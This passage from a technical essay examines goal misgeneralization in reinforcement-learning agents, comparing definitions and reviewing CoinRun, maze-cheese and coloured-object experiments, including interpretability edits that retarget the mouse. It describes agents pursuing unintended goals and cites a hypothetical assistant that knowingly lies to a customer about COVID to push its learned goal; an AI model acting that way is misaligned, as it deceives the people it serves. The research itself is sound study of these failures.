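The intended target enters this definition only through the low reward. The agent mixture covers every candidate goal, so a policy scores well if its movements fit any one of them. Langosco and colleagues' verbal definition also requires that the agent appear to optimize a reward different from the one used in training. The formula omits this requirement, so a mouse that headed for the cheese too slowly to reach it in time could also satisfy it. Ruling this out would require checking which reward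 function best fits the trajectory, which the same mathematics allows.

### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where the possible goals were the accessible squares. They did not train a network for this. They constructed four sets of trajectories by hand, each run beginning at a random square:

- In the "in-distribution" set, the goal is in its usual place and each trajectory takes the shortest path to it.
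- In the "goal misgeneralization" set, the goal has moved but each trajectory still takes the shortest path to the old place. They designed this set to match what they had seen the mouse do.
- In the "capability failure" set, the goal is in its usual place and the trajectory wanders at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross one particular route to the goal, it follows that route to the end, as a policy that had memorized a single route might.
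- In the "robust" set, the goal has moved and each trajectory takes the shortest path to its new place.

| Trajectories | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a better fit. For the goal misgeneralization set, the difference of 15.9 means the trajectories are about 8 million times more probable under the agent description than under the device description.

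The robust policy can reach any square, but we know only that the misgeneralizing policy can reach one. Both count as agents with probability 0.9999. A program containing only directions to a single square would produce the same trajectories as the misgeneralizing policy and get the same score. The check therefore distinguishes walking to a fixed place from wandering, as the definition requires, but it cannot show whether a policy could have reached the moved goal.

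The low figure for the capability failure set also needs care, because both descriptions fit those trajectories badly and the device description is only slightly better. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for purely random movement, which they gave a 0.08 probability of being an agent. In neither case had anyone found a good mechanical account of the behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues computed these probabilities only for the gridworld. They acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise points out that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small gridworlds. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal, instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. But a mouse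 could score highly on such a scale for going to the corner and still be unable to go anywhere else.

### An agent that only moves right

The definition is harder to apply to an agent that moves right without seeking any place, as the CoinRun agent may do. Running in circles and following walls count as device behaviour, and "always move right" is an even simpler rule.

A small calculation with the formulas of Orseau and colleagues shows how much depends on the setup. Suppose a system walks T steps right to the closed end of a corridor. If its goal is that end square, every step is the single best move, and the walk has probability 1/(T + 1). With N equally likely goals, the agent mixture therefore gives the walk a probability of about 1/(N(T + 1)). A device in their experiment reacts to the kind of square ahead and to its own last move. On this walk, it makes the same response to the same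 situation T times, which has probability 6/((T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3)).

For a walk of 10 steps, the device figure is 1/286. If the observer considers 4 possible goals, the agent figure is 1/44 and the system is an agent with probability 0.87. If the observer considers 100 possible goals, the probability falls to about 0.21. Lengthening the corridor to 30 steps then raises it to about 0.64. The system follows the same rule in all three cases. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence because they intend the probability to reflect the observer's assumptions and background knowledge.

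The real CoinRun agent is more plausibly an agent than this walker. It also jumps over chasms and dodges enemies, so a mechanical description would have to list its responses to many arrangements of obstacles. "It is trying to get as far right as possible" is much shorter, just as "it wants to win" is for AlphaGo. Langosco and colleagues treat moving right as a goal in itself, which their definition permits because a reward function can reward moves as well as places. But nobody has done the calculation for CoinRun.

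### Adding a condition about ability

Under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents that goal internally.

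They call a model capable of a task if developers can tune it to do the task well, and can do so quickly compared with training a model from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little further training. They stress that this definition is provisional, and they give no threshold for "quickly". If a model is not capable of pursuing the intended goal, they would call its failure a capability failure, even if it pursues something else very skillfully.

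Shah and colleagues use a flight-booking assistant to illustrate what might count as a capability. The assistant scores flights on three features: cost, number of stops, and whether any flight is at night. It learns a weight for each feature from a customer's past choices. For the sake of the example, Shah and colleagues count changing the weights as quick tuning. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because that only takes a change of weights, but not the option with the fewest daytime flights, because that would take a feature it doesn't have.

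### Three possible CoinRun agents

Three imagined agents illustrate the difference between the definitions. All three run skilfully past a moved coin to the end of the level.

| Agent | Definition of Langosco and colleagues | Definition of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the coin and passes it | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization, if a little tuning would make it steer by the coin |
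| Cannot see the coin | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure, unless tuning would quickly teach it to detect coins |
| Only moves right | Goal misgeneralization, if the agent description fits better than the device description | Depends on how quickly tuning would teach it to head for a particular spot |

The two definitions differ most clearly on an agent that cannot see the coin. Langosco and colleagues evidently mean their definition to include it, since their introductory example is an agent that "might not recognize the coin" once it has moved. For Shah and colleagues, the coin's position is like the missing feature in the flight example. But a neural network is more flexible than three fixed features, because further training can also change the layers that process the picture. A network that already detects saws and enemies might learn to detect coins quite fast.

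The comparison with training from scratch makes this more likely. A new agent would have to learn to jump, dodge and survive before it could collect any distant coin. A trained agent already does all this, so it should learn almost any CoinRun task faster. If any large reduction in training counts as "quick", even an agent blind to the coin could qualify as capable of collecting it, and the two definitions would rarely give different results. They could often differ if "quick" means a few dozen levels. Only retraining experiments can show which agents would qualify.

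If the agent that only moves right is better described as a device, it falls outside the definition of Langosco and colleagues, even though it clears every obstacle. It would be odd to group it with a policy that wanders at random. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem because they ask only whether the behaviour amounts to doing some task well, without comparing agents with devices, and reaching the end of the level is such a task.

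Shah and colleagues count the CoinRun result as goal misgeneralization. Their evidence is the average rewards of agents trained with different ranges of coin positions, not how fast the original agent could be tuned. Their working criteria for examples are also looser than their definition. The model must visibly keep some clear capabilities, but not necessarily the ones that the intended goal requires.

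### What "trying" would mean for such an agent

Philosophers have long analyzed ability in terms of trying. On the simplest version, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this to machine learning. On their account, a model can do a task if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They say a model is trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task.

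This account fits the usual interpretation of CoinRun well. Harding and Sharadin apply it to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Such training makes a chatbot try less often, but generally leaves it able to succeed when it does try, and a cleverly worded prompt can bring the behaviour back. An agent that could collect the coin but heads for the end of the level would similarly have an ability it doesn't try to use.

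To find out whether a model is trying to do a task, Harding and Sharadin propose changing its input. If it is trying, its output should change when the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer if the 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to output 57 whatever the question also gives the right sum, but it still outputs 57 when the 23 changes, so it was not adding.

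We can test whether the CoinRun agent is trying to get the coin by moving the coin and leaving everything else in place. If the agent ignores the coin and makes the same moves as before, then by this test it is not trying to get the coin, and it was not trying to in training either. Its thousands of successes in training are excellent evidence that it can reach the end of a level, but no evidence that it can collect coins.

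The next step in Harding and Sharadin's procedure is to discard every output that was not an attempt and see how often the rest succeeded. If an agent always ignores the coin, no outputs remain and the test gives no result. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about ability when a model tries in only a narrow range of cases. They also leave open how to test for trying in models trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, the kind at issue here.

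Researchers could still give the word a use. They could look for cases where the agent does respond to the object. The related maze network that sometimes went to cheese outside its training region offers such cases, and researchers could count how often its attempts succeed. They could also look inside the network, as Harding and Sharadin recommend when behaviour is not enough. If some internal signal specifies where the agent is heading, setting that signal to the cheese's square would be a reasonable counterpart of making the mouse try.

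Neither approach works for an agent that only moves right, because no circumstances make it head for a coin and it has no internal signal specifying a destination that researchers could change. Further training could add such a signal, but Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so the result would be a different model. They accept that success after very little further training is indirect evidence about the original, which brings their view close to that of Shah and colleagues. Without such evidence, there is no clear answer to what this agent would do if it tried to reach a coin.

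A common repair to the philosophical account requires that some practically available action would lead to success. For language models, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by how probable the model makes the action. Applied to the mouse, this gives a firmer verdict, because it counts against ability whenever the network makes the turns towards the cheese very improbable. But a mouse that strongly preferred the corner would have the same probabilities as one that did not know the way to the cheese, so the repair removes the distinction between preference and inability that the account was supposed to draw.

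### What the weaker definition gives up

One objection to the third position is that it saves the finding by making it less interesting. The CoinRun result was alarming largely because it suggested that the agent had every ability it needed to reach the coin but did something else. If an agent that cannot detect the coin also qualifies, the result may amount to a failure to learn to detect it. Shah and colleagues say that their definition, which includes a condition about ability, "more precisely identifies the situations that we are concerned about".

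Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures to come from models that in some sense know their behaviour is not what the designers intended. In one hypothetical case, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic has learned to book restaurants for a customer called Alice. During the pandemic she asks for a video call. The assistant knows what she wants, but presses her to go to the restaurant and tells her falsely that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. A network that doesn't register the coin has no comparable knowledge of its error. Langosco and colleagues' definition covers both cases.

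The reply is that harm depends on what a system does, not on what else it could have done. The agent that followed a misleading partner around the coloured spheres would have incurred penalties just as large if it had been able to find the right order alone but had still followed the partner.

CoinRun alone cannot support this reply. Only the coin earns reward, so an agent that runs skilfully past it scores zero, as does one that gets stuck at the first obstacle. Competence at reaching the wrong place makes the outcome worse only if that place, or something on the way to it, is worse than staying put. The spheres experiment meets that condition because the agent loses a point for entering a wrong sphere.

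## Whether the agent can see the coin or the cheese

An agent cannot steer by an object it does not detect. If the mouse's network does not detect cheese away from the corner, failing to reach it could be a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, however well the mouse follows corridors.

The coin or cheese may be too small to show up in the picture. It may also be visible, but the network may not have learned to detect it because training did little to encourage this. But if the object changes the network's internal activity and not its moves, the agent sees the object and ignores it, as the usual interpretation supposes.

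### The size of the objects

The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture, which the game makes by shrinking a 512-by-512 picture meant for people. The maze game draws every maze on a grid of 25 by 25 squares and pads the space around smaller mazes, so each square is always 64/25, or about 2.6, pixels wide. Cheese that fills its square covers about 6.6 of the 4,096 pixels, or 0.16% of the picture.

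Objects this small can vanish when the game shrinks the picture. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined 100 random levels of the maze game from the yellow gem and red line test. The lines disappeared completely about half the time and the gems about 20% of the time. Those that remained visible were one to four coloured pixels each.

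They did not measure how often the cheese disappears. If it disappears about as often as the gem, or even the line, that would explain some of the mouse's failures but not why it generally goes to the corner.

Networks of the same design can detect cheese. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of internal signals) that track its position in the network trained with cheese in a 5×5 region at the top right. Langosco and colleagues found that the larger the region where cheese appeared during training, the better the agents did when it could be anywhere in the maze. The cheese is therefore large enough for the agents to use at least some of the time.

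Neither result shows that the mouse trained with cheese in a single corner can detect the cheese, because doing so was much less useful in its training. The cheese could only help it locate the corner, whose position in the picture shifts with the size of the maze, and the outer walls mark the corner just as well.

The network's design makes some response to moved cheese plausible. Its early layers are convolutional, so they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture. A detector that responds to cheese in the corner will tend to respond to cheese elsewhere. But training may never have produced such a detector, and its response outside the corner may have no effect on later layers.

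Size is less of a concern in CoinRun because the picture follows the character and shows only part of the level. A network with the same 64-by-64 view also learned to detect coins.

### Detecting coins in ordinary levels

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network they had trained for about 2 billion steps on the original CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level. They passed a few thousand pictures from the game through the network, recorded the activity of its third convolutional layer, and broke this activity down into a small number of recurring patterns, called features. They then looked at which parts of the pictures activated each feature most strongly. One feature responded strongly to coins, and others responded to saws, walls or the ends of platforms.

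Coin detection influenced the critic, which estimates future reward. In this game, that estimate amounts to the chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. Hilton and colleagues traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, that the network had mistaken for a coin.

So a network can learn to detect coins even when every coin is at the end of the level and running right would be enough to reach them. This is the best evidence that a CoinRun agent can see the coin. However, the coins in these levels always appeared in similar surroundings. They were never in the left half of the picture, because the character is always at the center and the coin was always ahead of it. The end wall was always nearby, and the shape that the network mistook for a coin was also beside a wall. A detector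 that works in these surroundings might not work for a coin on a ledge halfway through a level.

Ordinary levels also cannot show how much the critic relies on the coin. Hilton and colleagues explain this with a toy example. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. If c is the rise due to the coin and w is the rise due to the wall, training requires only that

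c + w = 2.

The network could have c = 1 and w = 1, or c = 3 and w = −1. It could also have c = 0 and w = 2, which would mean that the coin has no effect. All three networks give the same estimates as long as the coin and the wall appear together.

### Detecting coins that have moved

Langosco and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing the critic's average output on 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In terms of the toy example, c was close to zero. But the critic may still have responded to the coin in particular situations, because effects that raise the output in some pictures and lower it in others can cancel out in the average.

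Their attribution maps suggest that it sometimes did. They calculated how much a small change in each pixel would alter the critic's output. The end wall had a large influence in both the training and the test levels, and the coin, enemies and saws occasionally did too. They looked only at the size of the influence because its direction was often hard to interpret. Saws, for example, sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

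Members of the same team also placed the network from *Understanding RL Vision* in levels with moved coins. Like the team's own agents, it ignored any coin it did not run into by accident. When they repeated the feature analysis on these levels, they found several features that responded to coins instead of one clear coin feature, and some of these also responded to saws or coloured ground. Coins also generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. The team considered the results inconclusive because the network seemed to be sensitive to coins in a way that depended on their surroundings.

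Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level but pointed out several problems with the comparison. One is that the team had used a different version of CoinRun. The original shows the character's speed in two small squares at the top left of the picture, and the version with moved coins leaves them out, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed. This matters especially for the coin feature, which also responded to the square for horizontal speed when the character was running right at full speed.

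Hilton also noted that the team had used the levels with moved coins both to select the features and to measure their influence, so the original coin feature might still have been active but no longer influential enough for the method to select it. He suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their influence on levels with moved coins. He added that the pictures that activate a feature most strongly are extreme examples, so coins can appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins little weight.

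If the coin feature did influence the critic less, Hilton saw two possible reasons. The early layers might respond less to a moved coin, or the later layers might make less use of that response. He thought both were probably true to some extent. Only the first would mean that the network is worse at detecting moved coins.

### Why the critic cannot settle the question

These tests mostly concern the critic, but the actor chooses the agent's moves. In the networks of Langosco and colleagues, the actor and critic share their convolutional layers, so if the critic's output changes with the coin, the actor also receives some information about the coin. The actor may still receive that information, and even use it, when the critic's output does not change, because their outputs can conflict, as they did at the permeable wall.

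Hilton and colleagues tested whether saws influenced the agent's moves, but not whether coins did. When they edited the network to remove the effect of its saw feature and ran it on 10,000 levels, the share of levels that the agent failed because of a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead made the saws invisible and left the network unedited, the share was 32.20%. The agent's moves therefore depended on the saw feature, but the network also had other ways of detecting saws.

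They made a similar edit for enemies moving left but not for coins. Removing the coin feature might change very little on ordinary levels, since an agent that runs to the end reaches the coin anyway. Shah and colleagues came closer to testing the policy when they made the coin invisible. The agent's reward stayed nearly the same, but that would happen whether the agent could not see the coin or saw it and ignored it.

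To distinguish these cases, researchers could put the coin in many different places and train a simple program to work out its position from the activity of the shared layers. If the program succeeded on new levels, the network would evidently be registering moved coins, which would rule out the explanation that it cannot see them. The later layers might still be unable to use this information to choose moves.

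### The gem and the line

Recognition is easier to study on its own if the rewarded object is in a different place each time during training, because a later failure to approach an object is then less likely to be due to poor navigation. The test in which the agent trained on yellow lines chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time has this advantage.

However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek call this result "relatively weak", because the red line was invisible about half the time. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the visibility of one object does not depend on that of the other, both are visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10%, and neither in 10%. Suppose the agent goes to whatever it can see, has no preference between the two objects, and finds one of them at random when it can see neither. It would then reach the gem first in about

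0.40 × ½ + 0.40 + 0.10 × ½ = 65%

of mazes. The observed 89% is well above this, so the agent probably did prefer the gem when it could see both.

But the test cannot show whether the agent recognized the red line as something to approach. If it always went to a visible gem, and went to the line only when the line was the only visible object, it would reach the gem first in 85% of mazes. If it ignored the line completely and found one of the objects at random whenever the gem was invisible, it would reach the gem first in 90%. With 102 trials, a result of 89% is consistent with both behaviors.

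The agent must often have been unable to see the yellow line in training too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may therefore have learned a way to search the maze, such as following the left-hand wall, as well as how to go to a line it could see. If so, its success at reaching randomly placed targets is weaker evidence that it steers by an object than it first appears.

### A thousand agents and three colour channels

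Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler game without these problems. They used 5×5 mazes with no padding, so each square was 12.8 pixels wide and filled 4% of the picture, 25 times as much as in the original game. They removed dead ends so that the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

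In their first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial settings and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it reached first and how long it took. A trained agent typically needed 4 steps to reach an object, while one that moved at random needed 96.

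They also measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident. In mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, the agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line and remained competent, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became less competent.

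Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that depends on how the network receives colour. It receives the picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. The effect is easiest to see on the black backgrounds in their second set of experiments.

| Object on a black background | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | Visible | Visible |
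| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

A network can find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel. If it relies only on green, it cannot detect a red line, so the agent goes to the gem, the only object it can see. A green line looks the same to this network as the yellow training target, so the agent prefers it to the gem. A network that relies only on red would show the opposite pattern.

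The results largely fit this explanation. When the researchers offered 100 agents a red line and a green line on a black background, similar numbers preferred each. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that those agents used both channels. An agent's preference between these lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation. The original textured backgrounds contain different amounts of red, green and blue, which may explain why the red line did so much worse than the green line there.

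Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found exceptions. They trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the line. They expected no misgeneralization, but when they tested these agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each, and the researchers could not explain why. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

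An agent that relies entirely on the green channel may go to the gem in about four steps, and it would have no trouble walking to the red line's square, but it cannot detect the line. Its navigation skill therefore does not show that it can find the intended target, and its choice of the gem does not show whether it would prefer a red line it could see. Another agent with the same training and equally good scores may detect the red line well.

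Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several random seeds. But agents that all go past the coin or the cheese may still differ in whether they detect it, since training rewarded them equally either way. If they do differ, examining one network would not show whether the others detect it.

### Larger objects

Brown and Young give their agents an even clearer view. Their mazes are 8 by 8 squares, shown in pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, so each square is 16 pixels wide and fills 1.6% of the picture. That is about ten times the share of a square in the original maze game. If small objects were the main cause of wrong generalization, the problem should largely disappear in these mazes.

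The researchers trained each agent to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, placed at random in every maze. They then trained many of the agents again with a different object. In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and they recorded which one the agent reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 kinds of object, with 100 episodes for each pair. Their main analysis covers 108 agents.

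To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among the held-out pairs that were not near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time. The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were far from random, even though training had done nothing to determine how they should choose.

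Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence of all. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model represents each object by a vector φ, which has a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. It also uses a single table of numbers, M, which describes how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. In the simplest case, where the agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on an object φ, the value it gives to another object φ′, as a fraction of the value it gives to φ, is

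(φ′ · Mφ) / (φ · Mφ).

With the published values of M, an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross 63% as much as a red one, and a red diamond 29% as much.

The opposite happened with the gem and the line, where colour mattered more. Size may be part of the reason, since a line and a gem of one to four pixels can hardly differ in shape. It cannot be the whole reason, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found strong colour effects with large objects. The two studies also used different networks and kinds of maze.

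Agents still generalize wrongly with objects of this size. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, even though that stage did not reward reaching them. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

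The agents also left most objects alone. On average, an object's score was below the score for reaching nothing, so agents that could navigate well often ignored large objects they could have walked to. The mouse may therefore ignore the cheese for reasons other than its size. But the network may not distinguish even a large object from its surroundings. Black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the weakest influence of any colour or shape, so some agents may have had trouble telling a black object from a wall.

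Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about the coin and the cheese. Every training object appeared in random places, so no fixed place could become a proxy, and the results do not show whether larger cheese would have drawn the mouse away from the corner. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, which is more concerning because seeds mattered so much in the other study. They argue that the many symmetrical combinations of training objects serve a similar purpose to using several seeds.

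The training curves they publish for selected agents give some evidence of how hard it is to learn to recognize a new target. When the rewarded object changed at the start of the second stage, performance often fell and then recovered quickly. Sometimes it did not fall, because the new object had a feature the agent already pursued. These agents seem to have kept their navigation skill and needed to learn only which object to approach. The mouse trained with cheese in the corner might also have to learn to steer to different parts of the maze.

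## Whether the cheese maze network can steer to other squares

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks, each with the cheese on a random open square within a different-sized region in the top-right corner. The regions ranged from 1×1, where the cheese was always on the top-right square, to 15×15. Mini and colleagues studied the 5×5 network in detail, and their work is the best available test of whether a mouse trained with cheese near one corner can steer to other parts of a maze.

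The 5×5 region covers only 4% of the largest mazes, but all of any maze that is 5×5 or smaller. Training therefore rewarded the 5×5 network for leaving the route to the corner when the cheese lay a little to one side. The network trained with the cheese always in the corner had no such practice, so results for the 5×5 network apply to it only indirectly.

### How often the mouse turns off towards the cheese

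Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, with the cheese placed anywhere. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese inside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. In an earlier sample of theirs, the mouse reached it in 69.1%.

These successes are direct evidence that the mouse can reach moved cheese, so we don't have to infer that ability from its trips to the corner. Each time, it had to leave the route to the corner and follow a side branch, which a mouse that had learned only the way to the corner would not do. The network samples its moves from the probabilities it outputs, so the mouse may have reached the cheese by chance in some short branches. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the successes, and tests on the network's internal signals show that its choices at decision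 squares depend on where the cheese is.

The average hides a lot of variation. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the mouse's choices:

log(P / (1 − P)) = w₀ − w₁d₁ − w₂d₂ − w₃d₃.

P is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and d₂ and d₃ are the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The fitted weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ were all positive, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances was larger. On mazes not used for the fitting, the formula predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the formula made over a third fewer errors.

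Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner reduces accuracy the most, to 75.9%. Removing either of the other distances lowers it by less than one percentage point, partly because the two are closely correlated, so each can largely replace the other.

In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In another, it did not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. The shorter detour was no harder to walk, so a lack of skill at following corridors cannot explain the difference. The cheese seems to influence the mouse's moves less when it is far from where it was placed in training.

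The length of the path to the cheese also matters, but its effect is harder to interpret. A mouse that moves partly at random has more chances to turn back on a long branch, so its success would fall with length even if its inclination to fetch the cheese stayed the same. The researchers therefore compared mazes with short and long paths from the decision square to the cheese but the same straight-line distances. The mouse was far less likely to head for the cheese when the path was long, which suggests that length affects its choice as well as its chance of completing the trip.

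### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers called activations. By moving the cheese around and watching these grids, Mini and colleagues identified eleven channels that track its position. In channel 55, for example, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. The 5×5 network therefore registers cheese outside its training region.

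A channel could track the cheese without affecting the mouse's moves, so the researchers tested whether the eleven channels affect them. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of these channels into a run on the original maze, and let the remaining layers choose a move. If the channels affect the moves only by carrying the position of the cheese, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same position should change nothing, while copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other position.

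Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, although the 11% suggests they also carry some other information.

The 40% does not measure the share of squares the mouse can reach, because a move could stay the same if the old and new positions lay in the same direction, if other parts of the network still responded to the real cheese, or if the mouse ignored the cheese in both positions. The mouse went to the cheese when the copied activations placed it near the training region, but usually headed for the top right when they placed it in the bottom-right corner.

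The difference was smaller on a broader measure, the average change in move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Copying the eleven channels changed these probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The original online account by Mini and colleagues calls these results somewhat weaker than expected, but notes that such an average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

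### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If the later layers use channel 55 to find the cheese, changing the channel should send the mouse somewhere else. Mini and colleagues set one activation in this channel to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen part of the maze, and made no other changes to the network. The mouse often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked more reliably for targets in the upper right than elsewhere. When it failed, the mouse often went towards the top right as usual.

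This kind of retargeting adds no training, so any skill the mouse shows on the way to the new target was already in the network. Behaviour alone can mislead, because a mouse might be able to reach a square but have no reason to go there. The edit gives it something like a reason. For squares where the edit works, there is a good case that the 5×5 network is capable even under the strict definition of Shah and colleagues, which counts a network as capable only if a little tuning can bring the ability out.

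A commenter on the original account asked whether channel 55 was part of the mouse's motivation, as the researchers had suggested, or only a record of where the cheese is. The answer makes little difference to the question of ability. In either case, the edit shows that the mouse can walk to an unusual place, whether the edit changes where the cheese is recorded or where the mouse is attracted.

A more serious concern is that the edit may put the network into a state that no real maze would produce. The researchers chose +5.5 by trying different strengths on a single maze. But the copying test also redirected the mouse, using only activations that the network had produced on real mazes, so the result doesn't depend entirely on an artificial signal.

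### How far retargeting works

Mini and colleagues measured retargeting over whole mazes by removing the cheese, targeting each open square in turn, and calculating the path probability, their geometric-mean score for the direct route from the start to the target. In 13×13 mazes, the path probability averaged 0.647 over all open squares when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

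These averages are more useful for comparing edits than for estimating how many squares the mouse can reach, because they are not success rates. A mouse that moved towards its target with probability 0.7 at every square, and otherwise moved back, would nearly always get there if it had enough time. But suppose a route has 20 moves, and the network gives 19 of them a probability of 0.95 and the crucial turn a probability of 0.01. The path probability is about 0.76, higher than either average, although the mouse takes the turn only once in a hundred tries.

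Both edits increased path probabilities, but placing real cheese on the target square increased them more. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have ways of tracking cheese besides the eleven channels. The results from editing those channels therefore probably understate how well the mouse can steer.

Retargeting became less effective as the target moved farther from the route between the start and the top-right corner, though edits to seven of the channels still increased the probability of the path to the target, on average, at every distance. The mouse's tendency to go to the corner remained, so a low probability for a distant square could mean either that the mouse cannot find its way there or that the edit was too weak to overcome this tendency.

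### Cheese and top-right vectors

Another set of edits changes many activations at once. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the starting square, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step. At the starting square, this restores the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares it may not, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is.

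For the top-right vector, they compared the original maze with a version that had an open path to the extreme top-right corner. They tested both vectors at the decision squares of 100 mazes.

| Edit | Effect at the decision square |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse is much less likely to turn towards the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | Almost no change |
| Add the top-right vector | The mouse is more likely to head for the corner |
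| Subtract the top-right vector | Almost no change |

Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The mouse could still navigate but mostly stopped responding to the cheese. Random changes of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, according to Mini and colleagues, so subtracting the vector did more than disrupt the network. A vector from one maze also worked in others, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

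The opposite edit, adding the vector, also failed. The researchers suggest that if the network already registers the cheese clearly, the edit gives it no new information. If the mouse passed distant cheese because the cheese signal was too faint, strengthening it should have helped. The result therefore counts somewhat against poor detection as the explanation, at least at this stage of the network.

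Turner, who supervised the project, describes several effects of the top-right vector in a separate post. In some mazes, the unedited mouse ended up in a dead end below the top-right corner, reaching neither the corner nor the cheese, and adding the vector sent it to the corner. When he took a vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse navigated competently to the middle of the larger maze. This is only one example, but it shows the mouse reaching an unusual destination through an edit that did not involve the cheese. Very large multiples of the vector made the mouse's behaviour incoherent.

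### Later work on the same network

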